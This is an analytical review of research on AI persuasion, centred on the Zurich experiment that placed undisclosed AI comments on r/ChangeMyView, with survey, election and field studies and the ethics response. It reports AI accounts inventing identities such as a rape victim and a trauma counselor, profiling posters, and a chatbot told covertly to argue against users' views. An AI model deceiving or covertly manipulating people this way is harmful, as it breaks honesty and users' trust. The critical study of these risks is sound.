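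The published numbers don't support Munger's suggestion that the deletions could explain the entire effect. If the comments on all 583 missing posts had earned no deltas, and posts had disappeared equally often in each condition, the share earning a delta would fall from 18.0 to 8.1 percent for personalized comments, from 16.8 to 7.6 percent for generic ones, and from 9.0 to 4.1 percent for community-aligned ones. These are still 1.5 to 3 times the human share of 2.7 percent. Assuming that the missing comments earned no deltas is also probably too pessimistic, because the accounts earned 137 deltas in all and only about 70 came from the analyzed posts.

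The size of the bias also depends on whether the team excluded deleted posts when it calculated the human share, which it did not report. If it excluded them there too, the exclusion raised both shares, but the ratio between them may be about right.

The researchers may also have discarded some posts because of problems with the AI's comments. In their preregistered plan, which Munger quotes, they said they would delete any comment that they found ethically problematic or that mentioned its AI origin, and drop the post it answered. A comment that revealed its AI origin would rarely earn a delta, so dropping such cases would slightly favor the AI. The plan also allowed the team to check comments shortly after publishing them, so some posters could have read a comment before the team deleted it. The team has not published how many comments it deleted.

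### Casual commenters and busy discussions

The human share includes comments by people who were not trying very hard, because the team counted every direct reply to a post, including any that only asked a clarifying question. Munger objects that the comparison does not account for effort, since few people will write as much as a language model does. *Characteristics of persuasive deltaboard members on Reddit’s r/ChangeMyView* finds that the forum's most successful users write longer comments, cite more outside evidence and argue back and forth more than equally active but less persuasive users. The AI comments were also long and often referred to outside sources, so they may have done better than the average human comment partly for the same reasons that careful human writers do.

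The way the team calculated the human share may also have lowered it. Suppose one post attracts 10 direct replies and another attracts 90, and each poster awards one delta. Two of the 100 human comments succeed, or 2 percent. But an average person who wrote one comment on each post would have a 10 percent chance on the first and about a 1 percent chance on the second, for an average of 5.6 percent. An AI account that also commented once on each post, and argued no better than people, would appear almost three times as persuasive.

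The AI accounts usually wrote one comment per post, so quiet discussions counted as much as busy ones. The human share appears to pool all comments, which gives busy discussions more weight. Tan and colleagues found that posters are more likely to change their view when more people challenge them, but the likelihood rises more slowly than the number of challengers. The average comment in a busy discussion therefore has a lower chance of success. The team did not mention correcting for this, and without its data the size of the effect on the comparison is unknown.

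People had an advantage in that they could choose posts on subjects they knew or cared about, while the AI accounts answered whatever passed the filter and came up in the random assignment.

### How far the comparison with experts helps

The researchers' best answer to the complaint about casual commenters is their ranking of the AI comments among individual users, which included experts who had each earned at least 30 deltas. These experts had shown they could change minds on CMV, and presumably tried to. The generic AI comments still had a higher success rate than 96.5 percent of them. Munger calls the claim to the 99th percentile "completely meaningless" because most posters make less effort than a model, but that objection is much weaker when the comparison is with experts.

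The AI comments may have ranked slightly too low because some of the few experts above them were lucky. Someone who writes 30 comments in a year and usually persuades one poster in ten will occasionally persuade six by chance.

The ranking does not solve the problem of the missing posts, however. If the comments on those posts had all failed, the personalized comments would have had a success rate of 8.1 percent. They would have ranked no higher than the community-aligned comments, whose rate of 9.0 percent put them at about the 75th percentile among experts. On that pessimistic assumption, the AI comments would still have beaten the average human comment but would no longer have been exceptional by the standards of the best users. The published data cannot show how realistic that assumption is, because the team did not report whether it left deleted posts out of the experts' records.

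Experts may also comment mostly in busy discussions, and nothing in the ranking adjusts for how quickly they replied.

### Speed and the 16 drafts

The first challengers in a CMV discussion win the most deltas, so replying after about 15 minutes probably helped the AI accounts. That timing could explain much of the community-aligned comments' threefold advantage, but it is unlikely to explain a sixfold one.

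*Can AI Change Your View?* addresses this objection, reporting that the results held after accounting for the time between a post and its comments. That is some reassurance, but the team published no figures for this check, and elapsed time is an imperfect substitute for a comment's position in the thread. A comment posted after 15 minutes may be the first reply to an obscure question or the twentieth reply to a popular one.

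Choosing the best of 16 drafts also favored the AI over a person who writes one comment. The abstract contains no answer to this objection, since the selection was a deliberate part of the system. Whether it was unfair depends on the question. A test of whether GPT-4o argues better than a person should compare single attempts, but an assessment of the propaganda risk should include the selection, because a propagandist could use it too, at little cost. People also select when they rewrite a comment or decide not to post it.

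Other features of the experiment probably lowered the AI comments' success rate. Tan and colleagues found that a challenger who exchanges a few replies with the poster is more likely to succeed, although the chance is close to zero after five rounds. The AI accounts seem to have rarely replied a second time, since the released archive contains only slightly more comments than discussions. Human commenters could keep arguing, and the team credited their opening comments with any delta awarded later in the thread. Reddit had also hidden the comments of 21 accounts. If any of those comments remained in the analysis, they counted as failures even though the poster had never seen them.

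### What posters meant by a delta

In *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person*, Alpert and Adams (2025) fault the experiment for not accounting for how CMV rewards arguments. A delta is public, and a poster may give one to be gracious or to end an argument politely.

*Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView* (Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues, 2023) lists CMV's rules, which require users to award a delta when they acknowledge a change in their view and forbid deltas given as jokes or as a stronger form of upvote. Moderators removed one delta that a poster had awarded to someone for at least understanding the poster's feelings. But moderators can judge only the explanation that comes with a delta, and a poster who awards one out of politeness can easily write a plausible explanation.

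There is also evidence that deltas reflect more than politeness. Petruzzellis, Bonchi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relation between Opinion Change and Information Consumption on Reddit*, followed about 29,000 CMV posters for a year before and after they posted. Those who had awarded a delta were more likely to join or leave certain political forums afterwards. For example, users were roughly 20 percent more likely to leave r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, after reporting a change of opinion. This is a correlation, and people already drifting away from a political camp may have been more willing to award deltas. Still, we would have little reason to expect this pattern if deltas were only a courtesy.

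Awarding deltas out of politeness would raise the success rates of both AI and human comments, so it would not by itself produce a gap between them. But it could produce one if posters felt more obliged to concede to someone who described a painful experience, and the AI accounts described several. Because the experiment had no follow-up, a poster who awarded a delta and returned to the old opinion the next morning still counts as persuaded. The deltas therefore cannot show how much lasting change either AI or human comments caused.

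### Several models and possible bots

The CMV Mod Team objected that the researchers had used several models for different parts of the work. Mixing models makes it harder to attribute the result to any one of them, especially as the program that judged the drafts may have been biased toward one model's style and chosen its comments more often. Mixing them does not clearly push the result up or down.

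CMV users and outside critics also asked how the team knew the posters were people. Alpert and Adams suggest that the models may have persuaded other models. *Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) cites an estimate that AI wrote about 2.5 percent of a sample of 982,000 Reddit posts from January 2022 to July 2024. At that rate, AI would have written about 12 of the 478 analyzed posts. Even if all of them had led to a delta, excluding them would lower the overall success rate only from about 15 percent to about 12 percent.

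The proportion on CMV may have been higher by the winter of 2024–25, but bots are unlikely to explain much of the AI comments' advantage. People who use a chatbot to write a post may still hold the opinion and decide for themselves whether to award a delta. Human commenters replied to any automated posters too, so those posters would have affected the human share.

### Comparisons among the AI comments

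The comparisons among the three AI conditions are sounder, because the team assigned posts to them at random. All three kinds of comment went through the same filter, selection among drafts and delay, so these steps cannot explain a difference between the conditions. The habits of human commenters cannot explain one either, because these comparisons involve only AI comments.

Deleted posts are still a problem because the team discarded them after assigning them to conditions. If posters who received personalized comments found them unsettling and deleted their posts more often, the remaining posts would no longer be comparable with those in the generic condition. The team did not publish a count of deleted posts for each condition, which would help to settle this.

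With that caveat, the finding that personalized and generic comments did about equally well is more trustworthy than the comparison with people. It also agrees with the larger survey experiments, which found little or no benefit from using personal facts. The finding that community-aligned comments did worse is also more reliable than the comparison with people, although the team changed both the training and the mix of models in that condition.

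### Invented identities and claims of authority

The critics' other main objection was that many of the comments were untrue. In their announcement, the moderators gave examples of AI accounts with false identities. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor who worked on abuse cases. Others claimed to be a patient whom a foreign hospital had treated badly and a Black man who disagreed with Black Lives Matter. The Decoder found others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and one that claimed to have been a surrogate mother while arguing against a ban on paid surrogacy.

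Jaidka and Ahmed measured how common such claims were in the 1,532 archived comments. They had another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, label each comment separately using written definitions. To check the identity labels, they reviewed 50 comments that the model had marked as containing identity claims and 50 that it had not, and found no systematic errors. For the authority labels, they relied on an earlier study that had tested the same scheme on CMV. The table shows how many comments received each label, and a comment could receive several.

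| Label | Comments | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Refers to the identity of the other person or a group | 707 | 46.1% |
| Claims an identity for the commenter | 657 | 42.9% |
| Appeals to outside sources, such as laws or studies | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Appeals to personal experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| Appeals to what society believes or expects | 238 | 15.5% |
| Appeals to a position in an organization | 99 | 6.5% |
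| Appeals to formal training or credentials | 59 | 3.9% |
| Appeals to the forum's own rules | 2 | 0.1% |

A language model has no job, ethnicity, childhood or personal experience, so any claim to one in a comment it wrote is false. If the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments appealed to invented personal experiences. Most of these claims were more modest than the moderators' examples, and few comments claimed formal credentials. One typical comment claimed that its writer worked in tech and had met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts do.

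The Decoder treated the invented identities as part of the personalized condition. The archive does not identify the condition behind each comment, so nobody outside the team can check this. But 43 percent of comments claimed an identity, and if the three conditions were about equal in size, only a third of comments were personalized. Some of the false identities must then have appeared in the other conditions.

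The first figure in the table, 46.1 percent, is the share of comments labelled "identity targeting", which Jaidka and Ahmed define as a reference to the other person's characteristics. Their examples include comments that merely mention teenagers, American tourists or the Abrahamic faiths, so the figure is not the share of comments that used a profile of the poster. It may reflect CMV's topics more than the accounts' tactics.

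Jaidka and Ahmed also used a model to label arguments that encourage common errors of reasoning, such as treating a vivid example as proof that something is common. Two people checked 400 of these labels and agreed with the model about 95 percent of the time. The researchers had used the same 400 cases to improve their definitions, so accuracy on new cases is probably lower. In their abstract, they report such cues in "the large majority" of comments and list confirmation bias first. The most common cue appears in 43.8 percent of comments, and confirmation bias in 24.4 percent. Comments received about two of these labels on average, so a large majority may well have had at least one, but the paper does not give that figure.

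### Did these tactics earn the deltas?

Jaidka and Ahmed conclude that the AI argued very differently from people. In earlier studies of CMV, most human comments made no claim to authority, and those that did relied more on experience than on outside sources. People agreed and disagreed about equally often, whereas the AI comments contained disagreement more often than agreement. But the human figures come from other discussions and research projects, and even small differences in how researchers apply a label can change such percentages. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that a comparison with human comments from the same discussions is still needed.

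They also did not test whether comments with certain features earned more deltas. Other research on CMV gives mixed hints. Tan and colleagues found that links to evidence were associated with success. The AI comments often referred to outside sources, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not check whether the references were accurate. *Change My View?* reports that concession and empathy predicted changes of view across 3,051 debates, while direct challenges predicted the opposite. The AI comments contained plenty of both concession and challenge.

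The evidence on personal stories gives less support to the idea that the lies worked. Nabhani, Alkhatib and colleagues (2025) found no consistent link between storytelling and persuasion on CMV, and the most persuasive users told fewer stories than others. But most people can only tell the stories they have, while a model can invent one to fit the argument, such as that of the surrogate mother who opposes a ban on surrogacy. Munger plausibly expects such invented stories to be more persuasive than the truth, but the experiment did not test this.

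The Zurich team ran no condition in which the models argued without inventing a person, and none in which they disclosed that they were AI. Its success rates of 17 and 18 percent came from a system that combined leading models with a contest between 16 drafts and false claims about who was speaking. In one condition the system also had a profile of the reader, which seems to have added little. The published results cannot show whether the models' arguments accounted for most of the success or whether the other parts of the system mattered a great deal.

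## Do the effects appear outside short experiments?

Participants in the survey experiments described so far were paid to read a message or finish a conversation, and the original posters on CMV had asked strangers to reply, but a campaign has no such ready audience. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits persuasion into two steps, following the political scientist John Zaller. A voter must first receive a message and then accept it. If 2 percent of voters receive a message and 5 percent of those accept it, it persuades one voter in a thousand. Most experiments measure only acceptance, including those in which Hackenburg and colleagues set models against champion debaters.

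### What a persuaded voter costs

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues first measured acceptance by having 5,198 people on Prolific either chat with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about cheaper college tuition for undocumented immigrants, watch a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or watch an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher's video by 0.35. Five weeks later, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. In a second experiment, with 5,267 people and three issues, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds, and slightly worse on one of two measures.

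In the first experiment, the chatbot told some participants it was a human and others it was an AI, and its effect was the same either way. If participants believed what it told them, this is evidence against the idea, raised by the GPT-4 debates, that people concede more readily to a machine.

The researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms to estimate the cost of getting people to chat with the model. The ads first offered no payment, then a dollar. The table compares these ads and recruitment through Prolific with unskippable YouTube ads.

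| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect, in percentage points | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta invitation with $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of reaching someone divided by the chance of persuading them. For the YouTube ad, that is $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100.

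The chatbot looks cheaper only because the researchers discounted the ads' effect but assumed that the chatbot would keep all of its own. They had asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest answer for the ads because real campaigns usually have very small effects. If both kept 14 percent, persuading a voter would cost about $7 with a YouTube ad and roughly $340 to $530 with the chatbot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, since people who arrived through Meta engaged with it less than Prolific users did.

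It is also hard to get many people to talk to a chatbot. Of 8,253 people who saw the ad offering a dollar, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that talked to every one of them would gain about 5,500 votes. By comparison, a month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people. Chen and colleagues concluded that chatbots did not yet threaten elections much more than existing methods, though this could change if it became easier to draw people into conversation.

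### Three national elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025) tested whether a model could change people's preferences between candidates during real campaigns. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans stated how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a model randomly assigned to support one of the two candidates. According to Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?*, the researchers told the model to stay polite and positive, rely on facts, and show that it recognized the voter's own views.

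Gabriela Czarnek told Science in Poland that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, while the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points toward Trump. The researchers repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Shifts there averaged about ten points, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The Canadian effect fell by more than half when the researchers stopped the model from referring to facts, which fits other evidence that models persuade mainly by supplying information.

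The American effects were roughly four times as large as those of political ads in 2016 and 2020, but the conversations and the ads came from different elections. Chen and colleagues tested chatbots and ads side by side and found no advantage for the chatbots. They asked about policies rather than candidates, so both results may be right.

*Nature*'s *Peer Review File* contains the referees' comments on an earlier version of the paper, which covered only American voters. About a third of the initial effect had lasted more than a month, which one referee saw as evidence that the persuasion was not entirely short-lived. The same referee worried that people who choose to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to new arguments, and that distraction, cynicism or reluctance would weaken the effect in a real campaign. Random assignment does not solve this problem, because everyone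 in the experiment had agreed to take part.

Another referee asked how many participants had crossed the midpoint of the scale, because someone whose support for a candidate falls from 100 to 98 will still vote the same way. A third found the results mildly reassuring, since the chatbots had been polite and fairly accurate by the standards of cable news and social media.

### Eight weeks with a hidden instruction

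In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people noticed at once. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) examined what a company could achieve with subtler persuasion.

Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a phone app, and emailed invitations to 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. Participants first used the service for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

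| Group | Participants | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Argued covertly against their view | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
| Single-shot | 632 | Ordinary | Openly argued against their view |

The subject was universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The researchers chose it because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about work and money. In the stealth group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to add a sentence or two against the participant's position when a conversation involved jobs, taxes, automation or poverty. It could do this only once per conversation, and only where the point fitted naturally. For example, a UBI supporter who asked about unemployment benefits might get an answer that ended with a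 doubt about the cost of paying everyone.

Participants had given informed consent. The researchers told them how long the study would last, what it paid and that they might encounter persuasive information, but the design depended on their not knowing about the instruction. Ethics offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full review. Velez and colleagues came close to getting consent while keeping participants unaware, which the Zurich team had thought impossible, but Velez and colleagues concede that the warning may have made participants more alert.

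The next table shows the effects in the direction the chatbot argued, with 95 percent confidence intervals. For the last row, the researchers counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a yes vote and any other answer as a no vote.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 0.034 (−0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.305 to 0.412) |
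| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points on the yes–no item | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It counts as statistically significant because the researchers had planned a one-sided test, which detects movement only in the expected direction. On the yes–no item, the effect was not significant even by that test. The interval does exclude any effect close to that of the overt conversation.

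Timing explains part of the tenfold difference. Participants answered the questions immediately after the overt conversation, whereas the chatbot might have last mentioned UBI to someone in the stealth group weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. If a third had lasted, as in the American election study, the overt effect would have been about 0.12 standard deviations, more than three times the covert effect.

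### Why the covert persuasion did so little

Velez and colleagues had expected the chatbot to mention UBI to nearly everyone in the stealth group. After five weeks it had mentioned it to only a third of them, even though participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations. The researchers then added an economic news story and money-related topic suggestions to the service for all three groups. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned UBI to 60 percent of the stealth group, and 44 percent had had a conversation in which it clearly argued its assigned side. It raised UBI in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations.

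A more contentious subject would have come up less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the service, immigration in 0.3 percent and abortion in 0.04 percent.

The rarity of the arguments only partly explains why the stealth effect was so small. Being in the stealth group raised the share of people who saw an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the instruction affected only those people, its average effect on them was 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or about 0.07 standard deviations, which is still only a fifth of the overt effect. Participants whose earlier conversations had suggested the most openings for UBI saw more than twice as many such arguments as those with the fewest, but their views shifted no more. The arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about UBI per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt group.

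Secrecy does not seem to have been the main obstacle. In an earlier test on the same service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue to half of them that social media is good for mental health, and to give the rest a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the effect of the UBI instruction. The effect was 0.10 after three weeks and indistinguishable from zero after nine. The researchers had not preregistered this test, but it suggests that a covert argument can work when the person is already discussing the subject.

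A chatbot that argued more often or more forcefully would also risk driving users away. Even with the restrained instruction, the stealth group was slightly more likely than the control group to feel that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive or have it draw on slanted sources.

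### People who ask for an argument

This result need not conflict with the high success rates the Zurich team reported. People who post on CMV ask for arguments against an opinion they state, so the AI accounts did not have to wait for a subject to come up or steer a conversation toward it. A typical comment was about as long as the part of the overt conversation that dealt with UBI, and all of it could address the poster's own view.

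The two teams also concealed different things. The Zurich team hid the fact that a machine had written the comments, but CMV users knew that the commenter was trying to change their view. People in the stealth group knew they were talking to a machine but didn't know it was trying to persuade them. The Zurich comments were more like the overt conversation in this respect, because their purpose was clear, and the overt conversation also had a large effect.

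The field experiment did not count deltas, so its results cannot be used to check the Zurich rates. They are still a strong reason not to apply those rates to people who came to a website for something else.

### Looking for effects in elections and online

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence that language models had influenced the US midterm elections of November 2026 and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads. Republicans accounted for about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. He argues that if the ads had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

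This is weak evidence about conversational persuasion, because ads made with AI aren't conversations. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point effect.

The campaigns that used chatbots to text voters offer a closer parallel to the experiments. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes one run by Ace Parsi, a Democrat in West Virginia who adopted the chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI." Such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. But Tadepalli cites a campaign in which only 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those, or two or three of every thousand targeted, stayed engaged for an hour or more.

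Foreign propagandists have had little success either. In its first report on influence operations that used its models, OpenAI described five operations and rated none above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Tadepalli writes that many operations had ChatGPT reply to their own posts because nobody else did. But OpenAI's report dates from 2024, and the models have improved greatly since.

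Simon reached a similar conclusion before the midterms, calling persuasiveness the "easy" part and getting attention the hard part. He points out that in the largest survey experiment, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages. But conversations also demand more from the audience, because a voter has to choose to spend nine minutes in a debate, whereas they can see a post while scrolling.

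One reply to this case is that successful covert persuasion would be hard to detect. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, also doubts that models outdo professionals outside the lab, but considers their persuasive ability much harder to assess than their skill at mathematics or hacking. Researchers can study only the operations that someone caught, which may be the clumsiest. CMV's users learned about the Zurich accounts only because the team told the moderators.

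This reply has limits, because we would also expect to see no evidence if covert persuasion rarely worked. How easily outsiders could detect it depends on the method. Velez and colleagues note that a chatbot's slant has to appear in its answers, so auditors could find it by regularly asking the same questions. These audits would not expose a few dozen forum accounts, each posing as a different person.

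The other reply is that small effects can decide close contests, a point Velez and colleagues make about their own result. In a referendum with a million voters, a shift of one percentage point is 10,000 votes, enough to turn a narrow defeat into a victory. But that assumes every voter uses the same slanted chatbot for weeks, and the researchers expect smaller effects on issues where people have already taken sides. Estimating the effect of texting requires fewer assumptions. If a campaign texted a million people, 1.7 percent replied, and the chatbot had the five-point lasting effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, the campaign would gain about 850 votes. That could decide a very close local race, although most people who reply to a text probably won't engage as fully as paid participants did.

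People may also start bringing more political questions to chatbots, which would make them much easier to reach. Such questions are still rare. According to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues, elections and voting accounted for about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote accounted for about one in 10,000.

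## How the moderators, Reddit and the university responded

The Zurich team told nobody on CMV about its experiment until it was over, whereas Velez and colleagues told their participants in advance that they might encounter persuasive information. Within about six weeks after the forum's moderators learned of the experiment, they had complained to the university and informed their users, Reddit had threatened legal action, and the researchers had decided not to publish their paper.

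### A private notice and an ethics complaint

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025. They called the message "part of a disclosure step" in a study that the university's ethics board had approved, and included a draft of the results and a list of their accounts. They had therefore analyzed the discussions before anyone in them could object.

The moderators filed an ethics complaint and, as the CMV Mod Team later explained, waited for the university's answer before telling their users. The chair of the ethics committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair said the committee would examine such studies more strictly in future, but it had no legal power to stop the researchers from publishing. The university did not want to stop them either.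 It considered the findings important and the risks to users minimal, so it called suppressing the paper "not proportionate".

The moderators objected to publication because they thought it would encourage other teams to break a community's rules to get a paper. That argument holds even if this experiment did little harm. Someone can think a researcher broke the rules and still think other people should see the data.

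On Saturday 26 April, 40 days after the researchers' notice, the moderators told the forum about the experiment. They listed the 13 accounts that Reddit had not already removed. They locked those accounts' comments but left them visible so that users could read them in context. They kept the researchers anonymous and said they would remove any comment that revealed or guessed at their names.

The team answered questions through a Reddit account that the moderators had vetted. The researchers apologized for "any disruption" but maintained that the value of the findings would substantially outweigh the risks, according to heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit*.

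### Reddit's threat and the end of the paper

Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, posted a statement in the forum on the evening of 28 April. He called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and said Reddit had not known about it beforehand. The company had banned all the accounts and was contacting the university and the researchers with "formal legal demands". Lee accused the team of violating research norms, human rights norms, Reddit's user agreement and the forum's rules. He did not immediately reply when Ho asked what the demands might involve.

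By 30 April the university was telling reporters that the researchers would not publish. It told 404 Media that they had decided this "on their own accord". They had still been defending publication when the moderators went public four days earlier, so the anger on the forum and the legal threat probably contributed to the decision. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* quotes a fuller apology that the team posted later. The researchers wrote that they regretted the discomfort they had caused and had permanently stopped using the data.

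The paper was withdrawn, as the moderators had wanted, but its claim that AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones was already public and kept circulating. Four months later, the Swiss research magazine Horizons repeated it as a finding in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). With the paper withdrawn, nobody outside the team can use its data to check how far the deleted posts inflated the result.

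The university also promised to investigate the incident in detail and to review how the committee had assessed the project. As of early December 2026, neither Reddit nor the university appears to have announced how the legal demands or the investigation ended.

### What the ethics committee had advised

The researchers said that the committee had approved their study, but the university's account is less favorable to them. According to Research Live, the committee received an application in April 2024 for a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". One of the project's four studies would use chatbots in online forums, including Reddit's. The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules.

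The researchers could argue that they had followed the advice about informing participants, since "as much as possible" can be read as allowing them to tell people only afterwards. They told the forum that the committee had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. But they could not argue the same about the advice on the platform's rules, because CMV bans undisclosed AI comments and the team posted them for four months. Retraction Watch also reported, on 29 April, that the researchers had not heeded the committee's recommendations.

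The university said that this advice was not legally binding and that researchers were responsible for their own projects. This is broadly consistent with the committee's rules of procedure, the University of Zurich's *Geschäftsordnung der Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät der Universität Zürich* (2020), in force since February 2021. The committee gives an opinion on a project when the project leader applies for one. The opinion can be positive, negative or conditionally positive, but the rules contain no penalty for ignoring it.

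Whether the study had valid ethics clearance may depend on whether the committee's three points were conditions or only suggestions. The University of Zurich's *Tipps zur Erstellung eines Ethik-Antrags* (2025), the committee's guide to writing applications, warns that clearance takes effect only once researchers have met any conditions. If the same rule applied in 2024 and the three points were conditions, the study never had valid clearance. The researchers could have ignored mere suggestions and still cited an approval number. The press statements call the points recommendations, which favors the researchers on this narrow point.

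The moderators also alleged that the committee had authorized arguments based on values, and that the researchers switched to personalized arguments during the experiment without consulting it again. The university's description of the project likewise mentions values but not personal profiles.

The committee's procedures may have allowed the switch. Researchers can submit a group application for several related studies before they have settled every detail. They should return to the committee if a later change means they can no longer clearly answer "no" to a question on its ethics checklist. But a team that has already answered "yes" to the questions about deceiving people and about studying them without their knowledge can start profiling them without changing either answer. The checklist's question about sensitive information covers only what researchers ask participants to disclose.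 The Zurich team asked users for nothing and instead used a model to guess their ethnicity and politics from their old posts.

### What the university changed

The table sets the moderators' main demands beside what has happened since.

| Demand | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| That the university advise against publication and try to prevent it | The university refused, but the researchers later gave up the paper |
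| An internal review of how the study passed ethics review | The university promised one and appears to have published no findings |
| A public acknowledgement and apology from the university | The researchers apologized; the university's statements in the press contain no apology |
| Stronger oversight of AI experiments on people | The committee promised stricter review |
| A requirement to get moderators' explicit permission | The committee promised to coordinate with online communities before experiments |

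One example of the committee's stricter review is the checklist researchers use to decide whether they need to apply to it. In the spring 2026 version, the University of Zurich's *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026), the committee asks whether a study might conflict with the norms of a platform whose members take part. According to the notes, respecting those norms often requires working with the community's representatives. Researchers may sometimes depart from local rules, but they must weigh and justify any departure.

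That falls short of the permission requirement the moderators wanted. Under this checklist, the Zurich team would have had to address CMV's ban on undisclosed AI but could still have argued for breaking it. The committee may not have added the question in response to the experiment, since it is unclear when the question was added. It does not appear in the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences Ethics Committee's *Checklist to Self-Assess Studies Concerning Their Ethical Safety* (2022), which looks like an earlier English version of the same form. The 2026 form is weaker in one respect, because it only recommends an application after a single "yes", whereas the 2022 form required one.

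The university has also kept group applications, although the moderators had complained that these carried a high risk of abuse. Its September 2025 guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät*, recommends them for larger projects and still leaves researchers to judge whether a change needs a new review. The guide also requires researchers who collect data covertly to inform people immediately afterwards and get their written consent to use the data. Under that rule, the researchers on CMV would have had to contact the author of every post the AI accounts answered. But the guide's examples are secret sound and film recordings, and the committee may not apply the rule to comments on a public website.

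### What Reddit changed

A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed them, presumably the 21 that its filters had hidden. The filters probably missed the other 13. Alpert and Adams ask why, if Reddit could detect the accounts during the study, it waited for the moderators to complain before banning them, but Reddit had already hidden those 21 by then. The spokesperson said that Reddit had since refined its automated detection, without explaining how.

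Reddit announced broader measures on 25 March 2026, in a post by its chief executive, Steve Huffman, titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), accounts that use automation in permitted ways would carry an "[App]" label, and Reddit would ask some other accounts to prove that a human runs them. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that the labels would appear on profiles from 31 March. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that the human check applies only in rare cases, when Reddit notices signs of automated posting, and uses methods such as passkeys and Apple's Face ID. Accounts that fail the check may face restrictions.

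The Zurich experiment probably had little influence on these measures. Reddit had said in 2025 that it would introduce human verification because of the growing number of bots and "evolving regulatory requirements", according to PoweredbyAI's *Reddit takes on the bots with new ‘human verification’ requirements*.

Checks that a user is human might not have stopped the experiment, because a researcher posted every comment by hand. A face scan would have correctly confirmed that a human was holding the phone, but it cannot show who wrote the text, which is what CMV's rule is about.

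### The dispute over consent

The researchers argued that telling users would have made the study unfeasible, that the risk to users was low, and that the public needed to know how persuasive language models are under realistic conditions. They described CMV as "an ethical scenario" for such a test because its users ask for arguments against their own views.

The subreddit's users had invited people to argue with them, so the team imposed less on them than it would have on people discussing recipes. But they had not agreed to let programs search their old posts for clues about their ethnicity or tell them about a rape that never happened.

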